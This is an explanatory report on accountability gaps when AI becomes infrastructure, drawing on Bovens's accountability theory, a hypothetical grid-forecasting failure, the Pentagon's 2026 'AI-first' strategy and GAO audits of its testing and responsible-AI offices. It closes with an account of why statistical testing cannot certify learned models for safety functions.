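# Accountability for AI in critical infrastructure and national security

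## What is an accountability gap, and why does it matter that AI becomes infrastructure?

Governments, armed forces and the companies that run essential services now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, search documents, write software and recommend decisions. Many of these users operate critical infrastructure, meaning power, water, transport, communications and other services whose disruption would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health. Others operate national-security systems, which are government information systems for military, intelligence or related work and usually fall under different rules from civilian ones. In either setting, a faulty AI system can hurt people who never chose to use it and may not know it exists. An accountability gap exists when an AI system affects people or operations but no one can be made to explain what it does, correct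 it and answer for it.

US law defines AI broadly. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a law-firm commentary, gives the statutory definition, which covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. A simple program that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand fits that definition about as well as a chatbot does.

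On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their reports, websites and policy documents. Section 3 of the order gives the new term the meaning that AI already had in the statute, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order alters no law and imposes nothing on private companies, and older regulations and contracts keep the old words, according to *What’s In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. In October the Navy told all its commands to switch, as *A ‘super’ rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reported. On 13 November the Pentagon, which wants an "SI-First" military, renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Marine Corps guidance leaves the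 rules on security, privacy, acquisition and responsible use unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

References to "superintelligence" in federal documents need careful reading, because researchers already use the word for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability in almost every field. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described Trump's move as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. An "SI" scheduling tool in a Navy memo from November may be the same software as the "AI" scheduling tool from August. The definition could still change. The president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose new statutory wording, which only Congress can adopt. Arnold & Porter point out that a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under laws that rely on the present one.

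### What accountability means

Politicians use "accountability" mostly as a word of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) compared the word to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a narrower definition whose conditions a researcher could check. He was writing about the European Union, but his definition also applies elsewhere. It describes a relationship between an actor, which is an official or an organisation, and a forum, which may be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question that explanation and judge it, and the actor may face consequences.

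Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences for the actor. Some think it is enough for the actor to report to a forum and for the forum to debate the report. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, even if the forum never imposes them, because this distinguishes a real account from information the actor merely volunteers. He includes indirect consequences. An audit office, for example, usually cannot enforce anything itself, but it exposes mismanagement, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. A stricter definition would exclude most audits of government AI, which seems wrong.

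Transparency is the most common substitute for accountability. An agency that publishes a list of its AI systems has been transparent, and the list may be very useful, but publishing it does not oblige anyone to read it, ask about an omission or act on the answer. Bovens treats openness as a precondition for accountability. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of accountability for large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) call transparency without accountability "publication without consequence" and complain that writers on the subject keep treating the two as the same.

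Oversight differs from accountability mainly in its timing. A control-room supervisor who watches a tool and overrides it is steering events as they happen. Bovens would call this control, a wider category that also includes orders, financial incentives and laws. Accountability comes afterwards, when someone asks the supervisor, or her employer, why she did or did not step in. A Cambridge book chapter, *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, makes the same distinction but allows that a forum may also monitor the actor during events. Accountability can still help with prevention, because people who expect questions later behave differently now. A manager who knows that the regulator will ask for test results, for example, has a reason to run the tests.

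Legal liability is an obligation under the law to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Courts are one of at least five kinds of forum in Bovens's scheme, alongside political, administrative, professional and social ones, and he considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because judges work from detailed standards. But liability doesn't guarantee an explanation, since a company's insurer may settle a claim without anybody finding out what the software did. An explanation may also be required where there is no liability, as when a minister has to give parliament a full account but doesn't owe anyone compensation.

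### How a tool becomes infrastructure

Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, developed their account of infrastructure by studying a failed system. They were ethnographers on a project to build the Worm Community System, data-sharing software for about 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny nematode. Over three years they interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists at 25 laboratories. Most of those they spoke to liked the system, but most never signed on, and many turned to the young World Wide Web instead, which suggests that a tool can be popular without people coming to depend on it.

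Star and Ruhleder concluded that no object is infrastructure in itself. A cook making dinner takes the water system for granted, while a plumber works on it, so it is more useful to ask when something becomes infrastructure, and for whom. Of the eight characteristics they list, three bear most on accountability. Infrastructure sits inside other structures, and people build further arrangements on top of it. Its users notice it only when it breaks. And it grows on an "installed base" of older equipment and habits, which shapes whatever comes next, as when optical fibres follow old railway lines. This inertia also makes infrastructure hard to remove, since anyone who takes it out must rework whatever relies on it. Readers of Bovens may be confused that Star and Ruhleder also call infrastructure "transparent", because they mean that users look straight through it, which is nearly the opposite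 of what a citizen means by transparent government.

Together, the two accounts make it fairly clear why accountability weakens when AI becomes infrastructure. An official approves a tool for one purpose, based on evidence about that purpose. Colleagues then connect its output to other work. Each connection looks too small to need a fresh approval, and after a while the uses that matter most may be ones that nobody examined. The tool also fades from view, and a regulator cannot question conduct it has never heard of, so its first chance to ask comes when the tool breaks down. The growing difficulty of doing without the tool probably does the most damage. If withdrawing it would leave a control room without a forecast, a regulator's threat to order the withdrawal loses force, and Bovens's definition depends on the possibility of consequences. Star later added that people fix infrastructure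 piece by piece and nobody is really in charge of the whole, a characteristic that *The Anthropological Study of Infrastructure* (2016) includes in its list. If she was right, a forum may find no single actor to summon.

This argument has limits. Dependence on an AI tool mainly weakens the threat of shutting it down, and a regulator can still fine the company or bar a manager while the tool keeps running. Infrastructure also remains visible to the people who maintain it. Power and water companies already have engineers, regulators and incident inquiries that examine their systems more closely than anyone examines ordinary office software. How much of that scrutiny an AI tool gets depends largely on whether control room staff treat it as part of the plant or as another office program.

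### Foundation models, and approvals that go out of date

Much recent AI is hard to repair in a way that pipes and bridges are not. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on very broad data and that other companies adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the most familiar example. Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) and builds its answer one token at a time. No programmer wrote a rule for each answer, and the same question may produce different answers on different runs. As Chaturvedi and colleagues observe, engineers therefore cannot find and patch an error as they would an ordinary bug.

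Testers draw a sample of cases and estimate the error rate. Suppose a tester runs 300 independent cases and sees no serious error. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* passes about 1%. The tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is under about 1%, but not that it is zero. If staff consult the tool a thousand times a day, a 1% rate would mean about ten serious errors daily. The claim also holds only for cases like those in the sample, and only for the version tested.

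Somebody also has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a chatbot's answer to a medical question in which a reference library supports three of four claims, giving a score of 0.75. The software sends the answer to a human reviewer if the threshold is 0.85, but would let it through if the threshold were 0.70. They call the choice of threshold an accountability decision as well as a technical one. That seems right, because whoever sets the threshold decides which errors reach the user.

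An AI system can also change after release. The provider may alter its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), safety filters or standing instructions, and the customer may alter the documents it draws on. The system that a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later, according to the same review. Updates often improve average performance but can still make a tool worse at the task a particular customer cares about, so approval of an earlier version is weak evidence of how well the current one works. Some vendors let customers keep a fixed version, but usually only until the vendor retires it.

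### Five questions, and a power company

An inspector who wants to know whether a particular system has an accountability gap can ask five things:

1. Who knows the system is there?
2. Who tested it?
3. Who watches it in use?
4. Who can stop it?
5. Who answers for harm?

Knowledge of the system lets a forum ask questions about it. The person or organisation that answers for harm is the actor in Bovens's sense. Testing and monitoring provide the facts that any explanation needs. The power to stop a system is, strictly speaking, control rather than accountability, but it belongs on the list because correcting a fault that a forum finds sometimes means switching the system off.

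Suppose a regional power company buys a tool that forecasts the next day's electricity demand. The vendor built it on another firm's foundation model. A manager approves it as an aid for planners, who compare its forecasts with those that two analysts produce by older methods, and it does well. Within three years, maintenance crews use it to schedule repairs, traders use it to buy power, and the control room uses it to decide how much spare generation to keep ready. The company drops the older forecast, and the analysts leave.

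In the fourth spring, the model's developer releases an update and the vendor passes it on. The average forecast error on a year of past data falls from 3% to 2%. The error on the four coldest evenings rises from 4% to 12%, but this adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the annual average, and nobody looks at those evenings separately. The following January, the tool forecasts a peak of 3,000 megawatts and customers draw 3,400. The company has 250 megawatts in reserve and neighbouring companies have no power to sell, so operators cut off part of a city to cover the remaining 150.

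The purchasing department had a contract for the tool, but the control room saw only a number on a screen, with no indication of its source, and the regulator had never heard of the tool. The company had tested the first version for planning, but no one had tested the updated version on cold evenings, or any version for setting reserves. The two analysts had monitored the tool in use, though no one had made it their job, and the vendor checked only that the service was running, not whether its forecasts were right. An operator might have doubted such a low figure on a bitterly cold evening, but people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them hesitate, a tendency known as automation bias. The control-room manager formally had the authority to stop the tool at any moment, but she had no other forecast to use.

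The fifth question confronts the regulator with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The model's developer did not know that the power company existed. The vendor's contract describes the tool as advisory. The manager who approved it only for planning has moved to another job. The operators used the figure that everyone used. Bovens says a forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, every member, or each person in proportion to their part. He thinks the individual approach is the most morally adequate, but it requires good records of who decided what. Fining the company is simpler and may well be just, but it does not explain why the forecast was 400 megawatts too low. To find out, an investigator needs the version of the model that ran that evening and its input data. If the vendor has since replaced that version and nobody kept the data, the regulator can hold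 a hearing and impose a penalty but still get no explanation.

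## How fast is the Pentagon adopting AI, and have its own checks kept up?

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a six-page memorandum in which he told the whole Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The power company in the earlier example came to depend on its forecasting tool through a series of small decisions that nobody planned. Hegseth wants AI to spread through the department quickly and as a matter of policy, so a good deal depends on whether the people who test and review it can keep pace. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and official documents from 2026 carry that name.)

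### The January 2026 strategy

In its memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the Department of War (2026) asks staff to become "AI-first" by rebuilding each process as they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time, rather than just adding AI to existing work. Hegseth starts with seven "pace-setting projects". Three are for combat. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network is to support commanders from campaign planning down to individual strikes, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant deals with deterrence. GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents will produce AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for office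 work.

Each project has a single leader and must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. Users have to demonstrate a first version within six months. Every service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects of its own. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) ranks all of these by speed and impact, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. Commanders whose exercises don't make meaningful use of AI can expect a review of the funding for those exercises, so an officer who doubts a tool has a budgetary reason to use it anyway.

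Hegseth writes that the department must eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, authorisations to operate (an official's signed decision that a system is secure enough to run), test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so he seems to count testing and security approval among the obstacles, though the passage could also be read as a call to remove whatever slows testers down, such as a shortage of equipment. He adds that officials should approach risk trade-offs as if the country were at war.

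He also told the under secretary to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that does not come from statute. The board cannot waive operational tests that Congress has written into law. But the department's own guidance on responsible AI rests on memoranda, so on a plain reading the board could waive it.

Hegseth also requires the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when they choose a model. Thirty days is long enough to run a standard set of test questions, but probably too short to find out how a new model performs in every job that people gave the old one. The power company ran into trouble with an untested job of that kind. Hegseth sets a deadline for deployment but none for evaluation, though he doesn't forbid such testing.

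The strategy does include some accountability. Each project leader answers to the deputy secretary, so in Bovens's terms the leader is an actor with a clear forum. That is better than having nobody responsible for a project. But the deputy secretary's standard questions are mostly about speed. Hegseth asks the CDAO to measure how quickly teams deploy, how long their working cycles take and how many people use the result. He does not ask for a count of errors or incidents, though he does ask for a measure of "mission impact", which he leaves the CDAO to define and which could capture failures as well as successes.

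### GenAI.mil and Maven

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, at first with Google's Gemini for Government. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has said that its number of users rose from 80,000 that month to 1.5 million in June 2026, a nearly nineteenfold increase. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, which repeats his figures, puts the department's total workforce at about 3.5 million, so a little over two in five had used the service. Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The two increases are only loosely comparable, since GAO counted uses of AI and Michael counted people.

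Michael's office oversees the programme and wants it to grow, and his figure of 1.5 million doesn't distinguish regular users from people who logged in once. Even so, the department has given a very large workforce access to a general-purpose chatbot in half a year, and the users largely decide what it is for. Some of those uses are harmless. Michael's own example, which Fortune (2026) reported, was drafting a mandatory report to Congress. A clerk can see at once whether the chatbot has tidied up an email, but a logistics officer who asks it to summarise 80 pages of maintenance records would have to read them all to check the summary.

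The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is much closer to combat. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its analysts had more drone video than they could watch. The system gathers satellite images, drone video and data from other sensors. Image-recognition models then mark objects that look like, say, missile launchers, and the software plots them on a shared map alongside other intelligence. An analyst examines a marked object and may nominate it as a target. The software helps staff match the target with an available aircraft or gun, and a commander decides whether to strike. Afterwards, analysts use new images to assess the damage.

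An early mistake in this sequence can be hard to catch. If the model mistakes a water tanker for a missile launcher and the analyst agrees, the staff who choose the weapon have little reason to check the identification again, and the commander sees an entry that an analyst has already approved. A person still makes the final decision, but bases it on information that the software has selected and arranged.

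Systems like these also depend on data that other offices keep, and Hegseth's strategy presses those offices to share. Any office that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal to the under secretary within seven days. Recipients still need a security clearance and a valid purpose. But the duty to explain now falls mainly on data owners who hesitate to share, and sometimes the owner is the only person who knows that the data are unreliable.

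### The responsible-AI office

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020. In 2021 its leaders issued a memorandum with six tenets for applying them, which mainly stress department-wide oversight, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies. A Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (republished by StratML) followed, with 64 planned actions. Under that strategy, each military department and other component must keep its AI in line with the principles, and all of them have representatives on a Responsible AI Working Council. A Responsible AI Division within the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the council and helps the components.

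GAO reviewed progress after a request in the Senate report accompanying the fiscal 2025 defence authorisation bill, and published its findings on 14 October 2026. The division had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts as of February 2026, and 29 of the 64 planned actions remained incomplete as of April, according to Military Times. The count of incomplete actions is only a rough guide, because it gives trivial and important actions the same weight. The staffing figure is easier to interpret. If the three officials divided the Pentagon's more than 300 current AI projects among themselves, each would have over a hundred. They have to advise and coordinate rather than inspect every project, but that still takes time.

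The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI, and had not organised any meetings. Officials from four components said that during the gap they ran into problems that joint work could have eased. One problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, was that offices read the guidance differently. When the council resumed, it still had no charter setting out its members' duties or how often they must meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

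The responsible-AI office was already weak when Hegseth told everyone else to accelerate. The council stopped meeting before the present administration took office, and GAO counted the division's staff only a month after the January memorandum, which is hardly long enough for seven people to leave because of it. The better criticism of Hegseth's strategy is that he ordered the acceleration without first repairing the office.

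A reorganisation has since made the problem harder to fix. The Pentagon's leaders created the CDAO in 2021 and had it report directly to the deputy secretary to raise its standing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In 2025 the department had it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. Some analysts feared that this would make the department's AI work less prominent. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy head, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had allowed the office to work much more quickly. He may well be right about delivery, but CDAO officials also told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during the restructuring, so the move left the reviewers short of staff.

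At a hearing in May 2025, Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, said the department had plenty of people in senior roles but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". By then, GAO had been asking the department for years to specify which organisations handle which parts of its AI work.

### What ten projects can show

GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, one from each of ten components. They included tools that identify targets on the battlefield, process surveillance data and help with tactical decisions. Most of the officials reported at least initial steps to follow the six tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story by National Public Radio, gives the less comfortable answers:

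| Answer | Officials, out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The first answer is probably the least alarming, although it sounds the most alarming. Any serious team building a system to pick out targets should be able to name some risks, so the six may have done their work properly. The other four are more puzzling, because either their systems are safe enough to raise no concerns or nobody has looked hard yet, and the survey answer doesn't show which.

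The answer about requirements is more troubling. A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do, and testers later check the system against it. If the requirements for a surveillance tool don't limit how often it may misidentify a civilian vehicle, the tool can pass every test and still be unfit for use. Fixing this late in development usually costs far more than writing the requirement properly at the start.

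The officials who did not know about monitoring may have been working on new projects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the ten were at an early stage. A team two years from deployment can reasonably leave the monitoring plan for later, but waiting is less reasonable for a team about to hand its system over to troops, because someone has to arrange the staff, data access and budget for monitoring beforehand.

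None of the three figures can be turned into a percentage for the whole Pentagon. If GAO had drawn its ten projects at random and three of the officials had given this last answer, the 95% confidence interval for the share across all 300 or so projects would run from about 7% to about 65%, which is nearly useless as an estimate. GAO selected the projects, so even this calculation does not strictly apply. The officials were also describing their own work, so they had some reason to be generous. The survey does establish that such problems exist in real projects in several parts of the department, because people who work on those projects admitted them. An auditor could use it to decide where to look next.

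The officials had broken no rule by giving these answers. Czyz pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum, "so it's not a department instruction", although people who build AI at the Pentagon understand them to be important. A department instruction would bind staff. A programme manager who disregards a tenet may face awkward questions, but it is hard to see on what ground a superior could penalise her. This leaves the forum without the possible consequence that Bovens's definition requires, and the Barrier Removal Board could probably prevent even the questions.

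### The cuts to the operational test office

Weapons that use AI also face older checks that apply to all weapons. The most important may be operational testing, in which ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions to find out whether it works for them. The services run most of these tests. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is independent of the services, sets policy, oversees the testing of major programmes and reports on them. Its independence matters because a service that has spent ten years and several billion dollars on an aircraft has strong reasons to want good results.

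In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing office, writing that an internal review had found redundant functions there that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Accounts of the size of the cut differ because they start from different staffing figures. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, and that Hegseth's plan left 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, a cut of just over half. GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, about three-quarters of which the order removed. Hegseth also ended all contractor support within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year. By September 2025 staffing had recovered to 45 positions.

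The number of programmes that the office oversees then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The drop somewhat overstates the loss of oversight, because some programmes left the list when they finished testing or when the Pentagon cancelled or merged them. But the office removed others because it decided they no longer needed its oversight, and it had an obvious reason to decide that after losing most of its staff.

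GAO found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff named specific gaps in areas including electronic warfare. The reorganisation also abolished two directorates, one for emerging technologies and another for networks, space and missile defence. The office protected some capacity by creating two new units for cyber and space, which it staffed faster than most of the others, and GAO acknowledged that some of the office's processes had become simpler.

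Oversight of rapid programmes was weak even before the cuts. A route called the middle tier of acquisition lets the services skip many of the usual steps to build and field new equipment quickly. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to extend its oversight to these programmes, which fall outside its formal mandate. As of February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. The office's staff warned GAO that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires. So although the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute, a service may be able to weaken its effect by choosing this route.

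GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of this happening. That is only partly reassuring, because after the same cuts the office examines fewer programmes and will find fewer faults, even if just as many exist. GAO's figures also cover all kinds of weapons, from submarines to software, without separating out those that use AI, so they are evidence about the Pentagon's general capacity to test. Testing AI may well demand more of that capacity, since each new version of a model can require fresh tests.

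The public can also see less of what the office finds. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that it had removed all its public reports from its website. Reading them now requires a department access card, even for reports that had been online for years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into a detailed profile of American weaknesses. The concern is reasonable for new reports, since software can now combine facts much faster than an analyst could. It is weaker for the old ones, which any competent foreign intelligence service will have downloaded long ago. The law also still requires the office to publish its annual reports.

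In their letter, Warren and Norcross wrote that the department had still given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Congress had given the office 60 days from the 2026 appropriations act to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but by May the office had sent nothing.

### The argument for speed

Hegseth's case for accepting more risk has some merit. Commercial models improve month by month, and adversaries can obtain many of them, so an army that takes two years to approve a model will go to war with a two-year-old model. Until the new model is approved, troops must make do with whatever they had before. At the National War College in November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase will waste money or disappoint, and operational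 risk is the chance that a mission will fail, or that soldiers will die, for lack of the right equipment.

He went further in the January memorandum, writing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behavior matches what its makers or users intend. Taken at face value, his statement means he would accept some systems that do not quite do what they should.

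His argument works best where the existing method is poor and mistakes are easy to spot. A drone operator with a mediocre detection tool may be safer than one with no tool, provided she knows how often it misses. The argument is much weaker where nobody would notice the mistake. A fault that testers miss goes out to the field with the equipment, where "acquisition risk" becomes the operational risk he wants to reduce. A commander also needs some estimate of how imperfect a tool is to judge that having it today is better than having a good one next year. Testers produce that estimate, and Hegseth has cut the number of independent testers while raising the number of things to test.

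The case for speed would be more persuasive if it called for keeping the testers and making them faster. GAO similarly argued that proper staffing would help the CDAO accelerate adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, told Military Times that people should treat responsible AI and AI that works in operations as the same thing. The department seems to agree, at least formally. It accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the working council a charter and to address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short to call that a refusal.

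Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, had raised the same worry before GAO published its review. Their letter of 21 September described "growing concern" that agencies had put AI adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, so the department has reason to answer him. But the senators are in the minority and can't compel an answer on their own, and such a letter carries little weight unless the majority joins in.

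GAO has therefore asked Congress to order the department to act on two older recommendations. One is to define who does what when several organisations work on AI together. The other is to make a named official responsible for identifying the department's AI workforce and to set a timeline for the work, since the Pentagon does not fully know which of its people have the skills to build or check these systems. The department told GAO in August 2024 that it would assign job codes to its AI staff by September 2026, and that it needed more money to finish the work. By August 2025, it had sent GAO no further information.

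## Who checks the AI that helps to run power, water and transport?

Hegseth can order the Pentagon to adopt AI, but nobody gives American power and water companies such an order. About 80% of the owners and operators of US critical infrastructure are private companies, according to OpenMined, a non-profit group, and each can largely decide what to install. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They think operators are adopting it faster than anyone is learning to guard against the risks.

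Utilities have struggled with cyber threats since they began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with that period but consider the stakes higher now. A faulty control system at a utility could cut off a town's power or water, whereas a faulty model at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert.

Hackers can also use AI to attack a utility, which is a different problem from the utility's own AI failing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of US infrastructure, distinguishes between attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of federal risk assessments. An operator under attack is mainly a victim, but one whose own tool fails chose that tool, so a regulator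 can reasonably ask how the operator tested it.

People easily confuse these dangers after a breakdown. In late 2026 a nationwide ground stop halted US air traffic, and banks and Microsoft services also suffered outages. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* quotes a Democratic congressional staff director who cited the outages while describing public awareness of AI threats. But Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told a Senate hearing on 2 December that a misconfigured router had caused the ground stop. If he is right, the ground stop shows how fragile air traffic systems are but is not evidence about AI.

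### Advice, control and safety functions

How much checking an AI tool needs depends mostly on whether it advises a person, controls equipment directly, or carries out a safety function. A forecast of tomorrow's water demand is advice. A program that opens and closes valves to follow that forecast controls equipment directly. A device that shuts a valve when the pressure gets too high carries out a safety function, which means it stops or limits a process before it hurts someone.

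Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue Model, which sorts its systems into levels. Sensors and valves are at level 0, the controllers for individual machines at level 1, control-room screens at level 2 and site-wide systems at level 3. Ordinary business computers are at levels 4 and 5. The lower levels hold most of the operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines.

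CISA and eight other agencies, from the US and six allied countries, used this model to classify uses of AI in their December 2025 guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. According to the guidance, most of the AI at levels 0 to 3 consists of predictive models, while large language models usually run on business computers, sometimes using data exported from the plant. Much of the AI inside the plant advises staff, for example by analyzing old sensor records to predict when a pump will need repair, or by warning the control room of early signs of a fault. But some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that balance loads or help keep a machine in a known safe state, which comes close to a safety function.

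Electricity companies already use AI to balance load and spot odd behaviour on the grid, and transport operators use it to coordinate traffic and predict disruption, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper from the industry association techUK, reports that British energy, water and transport systems also use AI to forecast demand and detect anomalies, among other purposes. In early 2024, US agencies counted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI across all sectors, though some were only potential uses.

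Alongside that count, the agencies reported that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for work that was already partly automated, and expected it to take on more complex work later. In the Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues write, after a year of research, that sectors increasingly rely on AI for their core operations. Both accounts may be accurate, since nearly three years separate them. They may also differ less than they appear to. The power company's forecasting tool, for example, only gave advice, and such work was partly automated long ago, but the control room could not run the grid without it.

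Some proposals would have AI act on the grid as well as advise its operators. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking AI’s Grid Modernization Potential* suggests that AI could isolate faults by itself. Automatic action makes sense there because a fault on a power line can spread faster than an operator can read an alarm, and grid companies have used simple automatic relays for this purpose for generations. An AI system that also rearranges the network around the fault makes a much more complicated decision. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the promise of cheaper and more reliable electricity but also warns of new sources of risk.

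Outsiders know a fair amount about these general kinds of use but much less about individual installations. GAO withheld the names of the sectors behind its specific findings because the information might be sensitive. In Britain, techUK is still asking the government to map where operators of essential services use AI and who is responsible for it.

Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, also reports that even the most capable organisations are adopting AI faster than they are putting governance in place. His evidence comes from security chiefs in five sectors, who described problems they were already having. The organisers then fed the five sector reports into AI tools, which identified eight areas where the gaps were "virtually identical". The security chiefs' accounts are useful evidence, but the claim that their problems are virtually identical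 deserves more doubt, because a language model used to look for common themes in five long reports will nearly always find some.

### Why testing cannot prove a learned system safe

Engineers who design a safety function give it a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often it may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure stops the function from protecting anyone. If the device shuts down a healthy plant by mistake, the owner loses money but the failure counts as safe. IEC 61508, the main international standard, has four levels. The table gives the limit for each level for functions that work continuously, and the testing needed to demonstrate that limit by running one unit.

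| Level | Fewer than one dangerous failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |

The last two columns follow from a calculation. If a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without such a failure is e^(−*rn*). A tester who has seen no failure in that time can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest rate she cannot rule out is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The earlier example used the same arithmetic to put the error rate below about 1% after 300 test cases without a serious error.

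To show that a system fails less than once in 10 million hours, the tester sets 3/*n* equal to 1/10,000,000 and gets 30 million hours, which would take a single unit about 3,400 years. If the unit failed once in that time, she would need about 47 million hours in total to support the same claim.

A company with 1,000 identical units could collect 30 million hours in about three and a half years, and manufacturers of simple parts such as relays gather evidence this way. AI models change too often for this method to work well. If a vendor updates the model every 30 days, a careful tester has to restart the count each time and would need nearly 42,000 units to finish before the next update. As with the 300 cases, the hours must also resemble those in which the system will matter.

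Engineers have good reasons to trust ordinary safety software after running it for a few months, rather than 3,400 years, because they have other evidence. They write down exactly what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and review and test every branch. They also calculate the hardware's failure rate from records of its parts.

Engineers have much less to examine in a learned model than in hand-written software, because no engineer wrote the rules that turn readings into outputs. They can inspect the training data and the code that trained the model, but they can't reliably predict from either how it will respond to a reading unlike any in the data. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at any level above SIL 1. For small networks, mathematicians can sometimes prove that the output will stay below some limit for every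 input in a given range. Such proofs get much harder as models grow, and they require a precise definition of the dangerous behaviour.

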